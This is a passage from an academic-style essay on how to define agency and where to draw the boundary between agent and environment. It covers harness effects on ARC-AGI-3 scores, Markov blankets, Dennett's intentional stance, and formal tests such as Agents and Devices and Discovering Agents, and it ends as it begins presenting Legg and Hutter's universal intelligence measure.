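The gap is about 36 points at the highest setting and about 80 at "low". An earlier experiment suggests a reason. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but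 ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same explanation.

The agent could be the trained network that the two systems share, rather than either system. But a network that turns one text into another can't score on a long game until a harness feeds it the game and keeps track of what has happened. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* has a notation that fits this case, V(l, M, E), for the value of a program l that a machine M runs in an environment E. The program and machine together produce the agent. Michael Timothy Bennett has argued more generally that software does nothing except as some hardware interprets it. If the network is l and the harness is part of M, ARC Prize tested two agents that ran the same program.

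There is a good case for counting the memory as part of the agent. Nobody would test how well a person learns a game by making her forget her reasoning after every move. But ARC Prize also wants to compare models from different companies, and it makes sense to do that by giving them all the same plain interface. It believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize now reports both scores and treats them as measures of different things. This seems right, because a customer who uses the model with OpenAI's context management will care more about the score obtained with it, while a researcher comparing networks will care more about the score from the plain interface.

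The case is weaker evidence about boundaries than it may look. In Jiang's examples only the description changes, whereas the two harnesses are different software, and a model that remembers its plans plays differently from one that doesn't. The scores therefore reflect a physical difference between two systems. They also don't make the choice of boundary a matter of taste, since each score is a fact once someone has specified the harness, which can't be identified from the name "GPT-6 Astra" alone.

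### Looking for the boundary in the physics

If a boundary between agent and environment could be found in the physical world, nobody would have to choose one. The best-known attempt to find one uses Markov blankets, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 as a tool for reasoning about probabilities. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a burglar alarm that reacts to movement. A burglar, a neighbour's cat or a power surge can set it off. Another neighbour, John, has promised to phone if he hears the alarm, but because he has tinnitus, he sometimes phones when it is silent. For someone who knows whether the alarm is ringing and how bad John's tinnitus is, learning about the burglar, the cat or the power supply does not help predict whether he will phone. The alarm and the tinnitus form the Markov blanket of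 John's call.

For the general definition, draw an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly influences. The blanket of x then contains its direct causes (its parents), its direct effects (its children) and the other direct causes of those effects (its co-parents):

mb(x) = parents(x) ∪ children(x) ∪ co-parents(x)

Co-parents belong in the blanket because they are rival explanations for the same effect. If the alarm is ringing and the owner learns of a power surge, movement in the house becomes less likely, so the surge is in the movement's blanket.

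The neuroscientist Karl Friston applied blankets to living things. They are central to his free energy principle, according to which living systems keep themselves going by behaving as if they were inferring the causes of what they sense. In a 2013 paper, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that affect one another at short range. He recorded which particles influenced which, took the eight most densely connected as the inside, and used Pearl's definition to find their blanket. He labelled a particle in the blanket "sensory" if particles outside influenced it directly, and "active" otherwise. In a picture of the result, the blanket surrounds the eight particles like a cell membrane. Kirchhoff and other supporters of the principle have since suggested that anything with a Markov blanket can be thought of as a rudimentary agent.

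This boundary would be defined without reference to any species or material. But Bruineberg and colleagues point out that the picture depended on many decisions. Friston chose the number eight. He also left out the Newtonian forces between his particles when he recorded the connections. A different threshold for what counts as a connection would have produced a very different diagram. Since the particles mostly affected their near neighbours, it isn't surprising that the blanket formed a ring.

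The definition of a blanket also needs a choice. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found two definitions in Friston's work. Both divide a system into external states ψ, sensory states s, active states a and internal states λ. The 2013 definition concerns direct influence. Leaving out random noise, it requires that

dψ/dt = f_ψ(ψ, s, a)

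ds/dt = f_s(ψ, s, a)

da/dt = f_a(s, a, λ)

dλ/dt = f_λ(s, a, λ)

The internal states do not appear on the right of the first two lines, and the external states do not appear on the right of the last two, so the inside and the outside affect each other only through the blanket. The later definition concerns the system's long-run statistics, written p*:

p*(ψ, λ | s, a) = p*(ψ | s, a) p*(λ | s, a)

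In words, someone who knows the current state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by looking at the inside.

Biehl and colleagues proved with counterexamples that neither definition implies the other. Suppose something inside pushes something outside up, and the outside thing pushes the inside thing down equally strongly in return. The two influence each other directly, yet they may be statistically independent at any given moment. Conversely, the effect of an outside event can pass through the blanket and leave a trace inside after the blanket has returned to normal. The inside and the outside then remain correlated even though they have no direct contact.

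Some later papers add an assumption under which the four groups of states form a chain, from external to sensory to active to internal. The sensory states then have no direct effect on the internal states, and the active states have none on the external states, so Biehl and colleagues doubt that it still makes sense to call them sensory and active. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that some of these observations are correct but that none of them confound the principle. Biehl and colleagues allow that its general ideas may be worth pursuing. But anyone who wants to use blankets to find agents needs the labels to fit, since the inside looks like an agent mostly because it senses and acts.

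Bruineberg and colleagues add an example in which the blanket is in the wrong place. A doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer and the leg kicks. Nerve cells in the spine cause the kick, and either the hammer or a command from the patient's brain can set them off. Suppose the command is an internal state. The spinal cells are its effect, and the hammer is another cause of that effect, so the hammer is a co-parent and falls on the blanket. By Friston's rule, the hammer is then one of the patient's sensory states. Counting the spinal cells as internal doesn't help, because then a stranger's kick to the patient's leg falls on the blanket instead.

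Where the blanket falls depends on how much detail the modeller includes. Adding the tendon and muscle through which the hammer reaches the spine would make the diagram less crude, but it would not solve the problem, because there is always a cause still closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest nerve junction. Bruineberg and colleagues compare blankets to the contour lines on a map, which are useful for describing a mountain but are not part of it. They propose the name "Pearl blanket" for the statistical tool and "Friston blanket" for the supposed boundary in the world, and argue that the tool's success does not justify believing that the boundary exists.

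Another defence is to relax the definition. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers the complaint that some interesting systems have no blankets by citing work on "soft" blankets, which may leak. An index measures the leak and is zero for a strict blanket. As a system's number of dimensions grows, the probability of finding a soft blanket between parts of it approaches 1. This lets the free energy principle apply very widely, but it makes blankets much less useful for picking out agents. If nearly every large system contains a slightly leaky blanket, a thunderstorm presumably does too, and somebody has to decide how much a blanket can leak and still mark out an agent.

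A bacterium's membrane is a real edge, whether or not anyone models it. The objections are only to the idea that a statistical method could find that edge before someone has chosen the variables.

### Doing without the boundary

Some writers have instead tried to treat the agent as part of the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates the problem by comparing a person playing a video game with one who lives in the world she is acting on. The player is outside the game. She acts through a controller and sees the results on a screen, and nothing in the game can tamper with her brain. Legg and Hutter's loop describes an agent like the player.

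A robot in a warehouse, by contrast, consists of the same kind of matter as the shelves, and a falling box can damage the computer that chooses its actions. The robot is much smaller than the world it has to understand, so it can't store a complete model of that world, which would have to include a model of the robot itself. It may also rewrite its own program. Demski and Garrabrant describe what a theory of such agents would need to explain, but they do not define them, and they leave readers to recognise the agent in each example.

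Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already proposed a formal measure in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), which builds on both universal intelligence and the idea of valuing a program together with the machine that runs it. In their account, the environment runs the agent's program, within its own limits on time and memory, and can alter it. A designer writes a starting program of limited length and places it in the environment. The program's score is the expected utility of the history that follows, where a utility function assigns a number to each possible history. A program can score badly because it takes too long to choose a move or fails to protect its memory. Neither can happen to a policy in Legg and Hutter's loop, because it sits outside the environment and takes no time to run.

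Orseau and Ring need a boundary only at the start, to separate the program the designer writes from the world that receives it. After that, the environment determines what happens to the program. But somebody still has to choose the program's maximum length, the utility function and the probability of each possible world.

Alex Flint went further and dropped the division. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint defined an optimising system as a physical process in which some part of the universe moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations, from anywhere in a broad range of starting points and despite disturbances along the way. A thermostat, a heater and a room together form one such system. Whether the room starts at 5 degrees or 15, it ends up near 20, and it returns there after someone opens a window for a minute. The definition applies to all three things together,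 so it doesn't matter whether the heater belongs to the agent or to the environment.

The definition covers more than agents. A marble in a bowl meets it, because the marble rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back when nudged. A building site may also qualify, since it tends toward a finished house despite rain and late deliveries. But the definition alone doesn't distinguish the builders from the bricks, and people who ask what an agent is usually want that distinction.

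Whoever applies Flint's definition must also choose which part of the universe to consider and which disturbances count. The heated room, for example, recovers from an open window but not from someone cutting the thermostat's wires. It is also unclear how to measure whether the target set is small. The range from 19 to 21 degrees is narrow on a temperature scale. But if we count the possible combinations of positions and speeds of the air molecules in a sealed room, far more of them correspond to that range than to all lower temperatures combined, so a cold room that warms up is moving into a much larger set.

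## Is agency a fact about a system or about how it is described?

Flint's definition and the search for Markov blankets both leave choices to the observer. If someone always has to make such choices, agency may belong to the description of a system rather than to the system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that agency depends on both, because an observer chooses whether to describe something as an agent, but how well that description works doesn't depend on the observer.

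### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's composition. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, and so predicts, without opening an alarm clock, that it will ring at seven. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

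*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) contrasts two views of belief. On one view, asking whether a person has a particular belief is like asking whether she has a particular virus, which is an internal matter of fact. On the other, it is like asking whether she has style or talent. Dennett draws on both views, arguing that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well, and that there is nothing more to having them. But whether the stance predicts well is an objective matter, as it is with a weather forecast.

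The intentional stance can be applied to anything, so its success is a reason to call a system an agent only if it gives predictions that would otherwise be hard to get. Dennett's example was the lectern in his lecture hall. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and this correctly predicts that it won't move. Dennett replied that this is no reason to credit the lectern with beliefs, because everybody could already predict that it would stay where it was.

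This reply seems to make agency depend on the observer's abilities. Dennett imagined Martians who know enough physics to predict a stock exchange particle by particle. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict a broker than people need it to predict a lectern. Dennett answered that they would still miss something real. When a broker orders 500 shares, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have reacted in the same way. The Martians could calculate each case separately, but without the idea of an order they would have no reason to group the cases together.

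In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing the data item by item, whether or not anyone has found that description. His examples are six pictures of black and white stripes, each made of 900 dots, some of which a computer flipped at random. With 1% of the dots flipped, someone can describe the stripes and then list the exceptions, which in theory takes about 73 bits instead of the 900 needed to list every dot. With 25% flipped, the exceptions take about 730 bits, so describing the stripes still saves a little, and with 50% flipped it saves nothing. Beliefs and desires are real in the same sense if they shorten the description of what a person does.

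Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody can find by cutting an object open but which physicists have good reason to talk about. He contrasted these with the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he had ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless. He called his position a mild realism, and philosophers still disagree about how realist it is. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test: a physical system really has a pattern if a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. Manolo Martínez and a co-author derive another criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one object when given another. Both proposals tie the reality of a pattern to program length, which depends on the choice of reference machine.

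Dennett also allowed that two observers might find different patterns in one person's behaviour. One pattern might be simple but often wrong, and the other more complicated but more accurate. He thought there need be no further fact about which pattern gave the person's real beliefs. So even the strongest version of his view doesn't guarantee that every agent has a single correct description.

### A dot and a moving light

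In *Agents and Devices*, Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. They define a device as a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent as something that pursues a goal. Using Bayes' rule, an observer gives each possible description a starting weight, multiplies it by the probability that the description gave to the observed behaviour, and compares the totals for devices and agents. In the theoretical version, each extra bit in a description's length halves its starting weight.

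Suppose a light appears to the left or right of a dot on a screen, and the dot then takes one step. In all 20 trials, it steps toward the light. If the dot moves at random, the probability of this is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If it seeks the light and makes a mistake 5% of the time, the probability is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The second description is longer. If it takes 10 more bits, its weight is divided by 1,024, and the odds are still about 367 to 1 that the dot is an agent.

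But the observer has not considered that the dot might step toward whichever side is brighter, again with a 5% error rate. Suppose this rule is three bits shorter than the description that mentions a goal.

| Description | Type | Probability of the 20 steps | Extra length | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps at random | Device | 0.00000095 | 0 bits | 0.00000095 |
| Seeks the light | Agent | 0.36 | 10 bits | 0.00035 |
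| Steps toward the brighter side | Device | 0.36 | 7 bits | 0.0028 |

The odds are now about 8 to 1 that the dot is a device, although the dot has done nothing new. More trials of the same kind won't change these odds, because the two good descriptions give the same probability to every step.

An experimenter could separate them with a different trial, by putting a reflecting card on the right so that the right side is brighter although the light is on the left. A dot that seeks the light should go left, while one that follows brightness should go right. If the dot goes left, the observer can save the device rule by adding an exception for cards, but this makes the rule longer. If the dot also detours around walls to reach the light, the list of exceptions will soon be much longer than a description of the goal. Dennett's view works best for flexible behaviour of this kind, where the shorter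 description has a large advantage.

That advantage depends on how the observer measures length. If every program counts as a possible device, one such device is a planning program with a goal written into it. Its description is longer than the agent's only by the length of the planning program, however much the agent goes on to do. Orseau and his co-authors therefore considered a prior that also penalises slow programs. But planning takes time, and if the prior penalises devices for that time but not agents, everything may look like an agent. They suggested correcting this by counting the length of each goal twice. The correction is reasonable, but another observer might choose a different one and reach different odds.

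The experiments used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only possible goals were to reach one of the balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and what was directly in front of it. Devices and agents started with equal weight, and the results, converted into odds, were as follows.

| What the triangle did | Verdict | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
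| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The slow route gave stronger evidence of agency than the direct one, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple reaction to the last move was a poor explanation for the longer journey.

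In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. When the hypothetical agent had to keep a single goal, the calculation favored the device description by about a trillion to one. When the agent could change its goal, the calculation favored the agent description by about 700 trillion to one. In a further run, the triangle moved along the walls, and the calculation favored the device description. The paper notes that an onlooker might say the triangle wanted to avoid the walls, but that goal was not one of the four. The calculation objectively determines which hypotheses on a list do better, but someone has to choose which hypotheses to list.

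### Beliefs that fit together

We can also judge a description by whether it stays consistent over time. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) start with a machine that has inputs, internal states and outputs, and look for a decision problem it could be solving. The problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the solver can't see the full state of the world and has to act on what it can infer. An interpretation assigns a belief to each of the machine's internal states. It is consistent if, after each input, the machine's next state is assigned the belief that Bayes' rule gives from the previous belief and that input. The machine's outputs must also be the best actions given those beliefs.

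For example, suppose a counter goes up by 1 when a coin lands heads and down by 1 when it lands tails. It displays "heads" when the count is above zero and "tails" otherwise. An observer can read it as trying to predict the next toss of a coin that favours either heads or tails by three to one. Each head should triple the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail should divide them by three. This interpretation is consistent, because a count of n then stands for odds of 3ⁿ to 1 and the display always gives a best guess.

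But the observer could equally say that the counter believes the coin favours one side by nine to one. A count of n then stands for odds of 9ⁿ to 1, and the display is still correct. With a count of 4, the counter's confidence is 81 to 1 on one reading and 6,561 to 1 on the other, and nothing in the machine determines which reading is right. The coin might even be fair, because Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily true.

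For this reason, Biehl and Virgo propose using the word "agent" for the pair of a machine and a problem it solves, rather than for the machine alone. Whether a given pair meets their definition is a mathematical fact, and the observer chooses which pairs to consider. The definition also requires the machine to apply Bayes' rule exactly and take the best possible actions, which excludes anything that reasons approximately. They say that they made these assumptions for precision and that other assumptions would lead to different notions of agent.

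Dennett expected the number of good interpretations to shrink as systems become more complicated. If a thermostat were connected to a float in a water tank instead of a metal strip, its "belief" that the room is cold would become a belief that the water is low. Such a switch is much harder with a system that sees, hears and moves around a house, because so many of its states have to fit the same surroundings.

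McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, asked how many systems have at least one good reading. A reading attributes to a system a goal and beliefs about its environment. The goal is to achieve some success at least once, and the reading is good if the system counts as rational, meaning that its behaviour makes this success as likely as possible in the environment it supposedly believes in. They found that every system has a good reading, though it may be trivial. For example, if no action can affect whether the success occurs, every way of behaving is equally good.

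They also asked which ways of behaving can be the only best one for some goal and set of beliefs, and found that these are exactly the deterministic ones. An observer can say of any deterministic system, even a falling stone, that it believes it will lose all hope of success unless it does precisely what it does. Random behaviour can't be the only best policy, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would each do just as well. The sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the detailed mathematics.

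McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of "no-go theorem" and suggest that it challenges the approach in *Agents and Devices*, since no special kind of behaviour distinguishes agents. The challenge is limited, because an observer who prefers short descriptions will reject the stone's strange belief. That belief has to contain the stone's whole path, so it is at least as long as a list of what the stone does. But the theorem does show that, in this approach, only the preference for short descriptions separates agents from other systems. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework provides no way to judge which readings are better or more natural.

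They suspect that limits on memory or reasoning could help. Suppose a driver wants to take the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns, he takes the first exit, and if he never turns, he misses both. His best policy is to turn at each exit with probability one half, which gets him to the second exit a quarter of the time. Random behaviour would not be the best policy for a driver who could remember. But someone then has to specify the system's limitations.

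Their work also shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from goals. Suppose someone posts a letter that has a nine in ten chance of arriving, and all she wants is for at least one copy to arrive. She never learns whether the first one did, so it makes sense for her to send another. An observer could say that she thinks the first letter got lost, or that she thinks it probably arrived but cares only about the case in which it didn't. She would behave the same way in either case.

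### Changing the consequences

The accounts above compare descriptions of what a system does. *Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and others, objects that such comparisons can mistake an accident for a purpose. If a rock happens to be exactly the right shape to block a pipe, its behaviour perfectly fits the goal of blocking the water. The paper also points out that comparing the lengths of descriptions is little use when a system makes a single choice between two options, because the description of that choice is already as short as it can be.

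*Discovering Agents* proposes testing for agency by changing what a system's actions lead to. In its main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips the opposite way, and lets it learn this over many trials. Choosing left now gives the better chance. If the mouse switches to left, its choice depends on the consequences, so it counts as an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

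The same method can find the mouse's goal. The mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it eats, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. To show that the cheese is the goal, the experimenter checks that the mouse still responds to changes in the cheese when getting it has no further effects.

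This test could decide the case of the dot. An experimenter could reverse the controls, so that every attempted step to the left moves the dot to the right. If the dot only responds to brightness, it will keep stepping the wrong way, but if it seeks the light, it will change its rule once it has had a chance to learn. The two descriptions fit the first 20 trials equally well but predict different behaviour here. On this account, agency is a fact about what a system would do, and no record of its past behaviour is sure to reveal it.

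*Discovering Agents* gives a procedure for labelling variables as decisions, goals or neither, but the modeller still chooses the variables. If she models a mouse seeking cheese but leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the mouse's goal. If she leaves out the mouse's decision, the procedure labels whatever the decision directly affects as the decision. Whether it finds any agents may depend on how much detail she includes. Kenton and his co-authors call a choice of variables a frame, and accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame.

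### Behaviour does not fix goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation still can't work out what the person wants without further assumptions. This is because people make mistakes, so their behaviour depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it.

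A reward function R can represent what a person wants, and a planner p can represent how she turns wants into behaviour, including all her skill and biases. An explanation of her policy π is any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. Because a planner can produce π whatever the reward is, every reward function is part of some explanation, so any goal is compatible with any behaviour.

The moving dot has at least four explanations of this kind:

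- It wants to reach the light and is good at getting there.
- It wants to avoid the light and always does the opposite of what would help.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces these steps regardless.
- At each moment it wants only to take the step that it takes.

Most people would reject the last three as contrived, and a preference for simple explanations looks like a good way to exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it isn't. Measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K, and take any pair that explains the policy. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the pair. And a short instruction turns the policy into the explanation on which the dot wants nothing. So, for some small constant c that covers these extra instructions,

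K(planner that always produces π, no reward) ≤ K(p, R) + c

The contrived explanation is thus nearly as simple as the simplest possible one, and so is the explanation that the dot wants only its next step. The explanation with the reversed goal is about as simple as the ordinary one, because it adds only two minus signs, one in front of the planner and one in front of the reward.

The result depends on a reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the right explanation has a one-character name, making it the simplest. They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the contrived ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to include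 how strong the bias is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A contrived explanation can avoid these details by assuming that every purchase was exactly what the person wanted. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about which behaviour is rational.

Observers therefore need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what counts as approximately rational or which goals are likely. Dennett's stance includes one. An observer who takes it starts by assuming that the system is fully rational and lowers that standard only when the predictions require it, and so never concludes that the dot hates the light and always goes toward it. This assumption need not refer to human beings, since the best action for a given goal is a mathematical matter. But Armstrong and Mindermann call an explanation reasonable when it agrees with human judgements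 about rationality. If observers use that standard to excuse mistakes, the definition again depends on human beings as an exemplar.

The result applies to whether a system is an agent, as well as to which goal it has. A planner that ignores its reward is just a device, so one of the simplest explanations of any apparent agent's behaviour is that it isn't an agent. Dennett can reply that the dot goes to the light under all four explanations, and that this regularity is real. That seems right, but an objective regularity in the dot's behaviour doesn't make it an objective fact that the dot wants anything.

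### Four claims about frames

Abel and colleagues generalize from results like these, claiming that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of "arbitrary commitments". They start from the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, treat adaptation as a separate fourth condition, and argue that each one requires such a commitment.

The paper's first claim, which relies on Jiang's results, is that an agent's individuality depends on where the boundary is drawn. The paper concedes that individuality may seem different in kind from the other conditions, since moving the boundary selects a different system to ask about. A woman and a woman with a stick are two systems, and both may be agents. The paper's case therefore doesn't rest on this claim alone.

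Their second claim is that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the choice of causal variables. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, for example, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall. They rely for this claim on the point in *Discovering Agents* that one set of variables may reveal an agent that another does not.

The third claim is that whether a system has a meaningful goal depends on a reference point. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. An old result about inferring goals is that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Abel and colleagues hold that behaviour alone can't separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, so something else has to.

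The last claim is that whether a system adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. Suppose a program always turns left at a red sign and right at a blue one. It adapts if changing its output in response to its input is enough, but not if it must also change the rule it follows.

"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" concludes that if each of the four conditions for agency depends on a frame, so does agency, which requires all four. The paper describes its argument as purely philosophical, and leaves an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof as natural next steps. Its conclusion is more general than some of the claims that support it. The second claim is only that the choice of variables changes the verdict in some cases, and the fourth is that it does so for many systems. Neither shows that the verdict changes for every system. A person who walks to a station, finds it closed and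 takes a bus may count as an agent in every frame that anyone would seriously propose.

The weakest step is from "several choices are plausible" to "the choice is arbitrary". A choice is arbitrary only if nothing favours one option over another, and the four claims don't show that. A sailor and a land surveyor need different maps of the same coast, and each has good reasons for her choice. People could also plausibly draw the foot of Mount Everest in many places, but it is a mountain wherever they draw the line.

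In some of Abel and colleagues' cases, there are reasons to prefer one option. The model that leaves out the cheese gets the mouse's goal wrong, and someone who adds the cheese can discover this by experiment. The zero reward fits every system equally well, so an observer learns nothing from it about any of them. The informative readings are not arbitrary just because this empty one exists. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing frames, although they find it unclear which principles are defensible. If that principle works, it would rank the frames but would probably not leave only one.

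The case about adaptation may involve two meanings of a word rather than two frames. "Responds to its inputs" and "changes its rule" are different properties, and a definition can specify which one it requires. *Discovering Agents* does so by requiring a change of policy when the consequences change. Someone has to choose the requirement, but that is true of any definition. Some mathematicians once counted 1 as a prime number, and later ones decided not to, but finding out whether 91 is prime took no further choice. In the sense that matters here, a definition depends on a chosen standard only if it leaves the choice to the person who applies it.

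### Velocity

Agency may be objective even if it always depends on a frame. A seated train passenger is moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track but is still relative to her seat, and anyone who measures her speed relative to the track will get 100. The question "How fast is she moving?" is incomplete until someone specifies the frame. "Is the thermostat an agent?" may be incomplete in the same way, and it could have an equally objective answer once someone specifies the boundary, the variables and the standard for goals.

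This is a good reply to anyone who infers from frame-dependence that agency depends only on the observer. It also fits Dennett's view that the observer chooses the stance, while how well it predicts depends on the world. But the comparison with velocity also shows that agency lacks a rule for converting a description from one frame to another, and an account of what stays the same between frames. Physicists have both for velocity. At everyday speeds, they can subtract a train's velocity from a passenger's velocity relative to the track to get what an observer on that train will measure. They also know that the difference in velocity between two passengers will be the same for both observers.

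Nobody in this debate has given a comparable rule for agency. If one observer finds that the dot is an agent at 367 to 1 and another finds that it is a device at 8 to 1, they can trace the disagreement to the brightness rule that the first observer left out. But no general formula converts the verdict in one frame into the verdict in another. A few things are known to stay the same across frames. For example, Jiang showed that a fixed policy earns the same expected return wherever the boundary lies, and a pair that is consistent in Biehl and Virgo's sense is consistent for everybody. These results concern what a system earns and which problems it can be interpreted as solving. A theory of frames would need similar results for the verdict that a system is an agent.

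## How do Legg and Hutter define intelligence for any agent whatever?

Legg and Hutter ask how intelligent a system is and leave aside whether it is an agent. Their measure, universal intelligence, is a single number, written Υ (upsilon). They wanted one scale for humans, dogs, flies, robots and programs without a body, such as chatbots.

### The working definition

Legg and Hutter began with psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. Alfred Binet identified it with good sense and "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances". W. F. Dearborn defined it as the capacity to learn or to profit by experience, and Robert Sternberg defines it as a person's skill in achieving whatever he or she wants in life. Legg and Hutter quote ten such definitions and find that in most of them a person deals with something outside herself, succeeds or fails at it, and has to learn because she could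 not foresee everything she would meet. They condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

The sentence comes from descriptions of humans, but it doesn't mention humans or any particular abilities. A statement that 52 experts signed describes intelligence as the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly and learn quickly, among other things. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, so an agent's intelligence could also come from abilities that no human has. They found Lewis Terman's definition, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", less useful because anyone who adopts it must then define abstract thinking.

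Legg and Hutter leave limited resources out of their definition, though some researchers think a definition should mention them. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes one by Pei Wang, in which intelligence is a system's capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter consider such conditions either superfluous or wrong. They argue that if every real system has limited resources, the definition need not say so, and that if some future kind of computer escaped the limits, it would be odd to call it unintelligent for that reason. They also argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They treat efficiency as a separate quantity, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation, so they accept an agent that looks up its answers in an impossibly large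 table.

### Adding up the rewards

To turn the sentence into a formula, Legg and Hutter represent the agent by its policy π and the goal by the rewards that the environment sends. Each environment has its own rule for giving rewards, and the measure covers a great many environments, so agents aren't judged by a single goal. A remark of theirs about testing animals suggests why a single goal would be a problem, since bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if success were measured by number of offspring.

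They still had to decide how to compare early rewards with late ones. The usual discount factor γ gives an agent an effective planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) rounds, which is 20 rounds when γ is 0.95. But any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Five moves are enough for noughts and crosses, for example, but not for chess. Legg and Hutter considered weighting the reward in round i by 1/i², which makes an agent look ahead in proportion to its age, as people perhaps do. They settled on a simpler rule, which admits only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's value in an environment μ is then just the total reward it can expect:

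V(π, μ) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Their game with two coins breaks this rule because it pays a dollar for every correct guess and never ends. It would follow the rule if it paid half a dollar for a correct guess in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. With fair coins, a player who always guesses 1 would then have a value of 0.5.

This takes the parameter out of the formula but moves the preference between early and late rewards into the environments. A coin game that gives most of its reward in the first ten rounds and one that gives most of it after the thousandth are separate environments, and how much each contributes to Υ depends on its weight. Some later statements of the theory put the parameter back. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives its ideal agent both a lifetime and a discount factor. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues,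 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-authored, says that the trade-off between short-term and long-term reward has no unique best solution in tasks without an end, so someone has to choose a discounting scheme.

### Which environments count

Legg and Hutter argue that the range of environments should be as large as possible. For example, if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. They couldn't include every conceivable environment, because some have no finite description, so no computer could run them, and most have hardly any structure for an agent to learn. They therefore admit every computable environment, meaning one for which a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward.

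Computable environments can still involve chance, since a very short program can specify that each coin toss has a 50% chance of landing heads. Legg and Hutter also point out that standard physics, including quantum theory, contains no law that is incomputable in this sense. They think that if physicists ever found such a law, the definition could be rebuilt on a stronger model of computation.

There are infinitely many computable environments, and they can't all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter give the simpler ones more weight, and justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that among explanations that fit the evidence one should prefer the simplest. Suppose an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, because the kth number seems to be 2k. But the formula

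2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48

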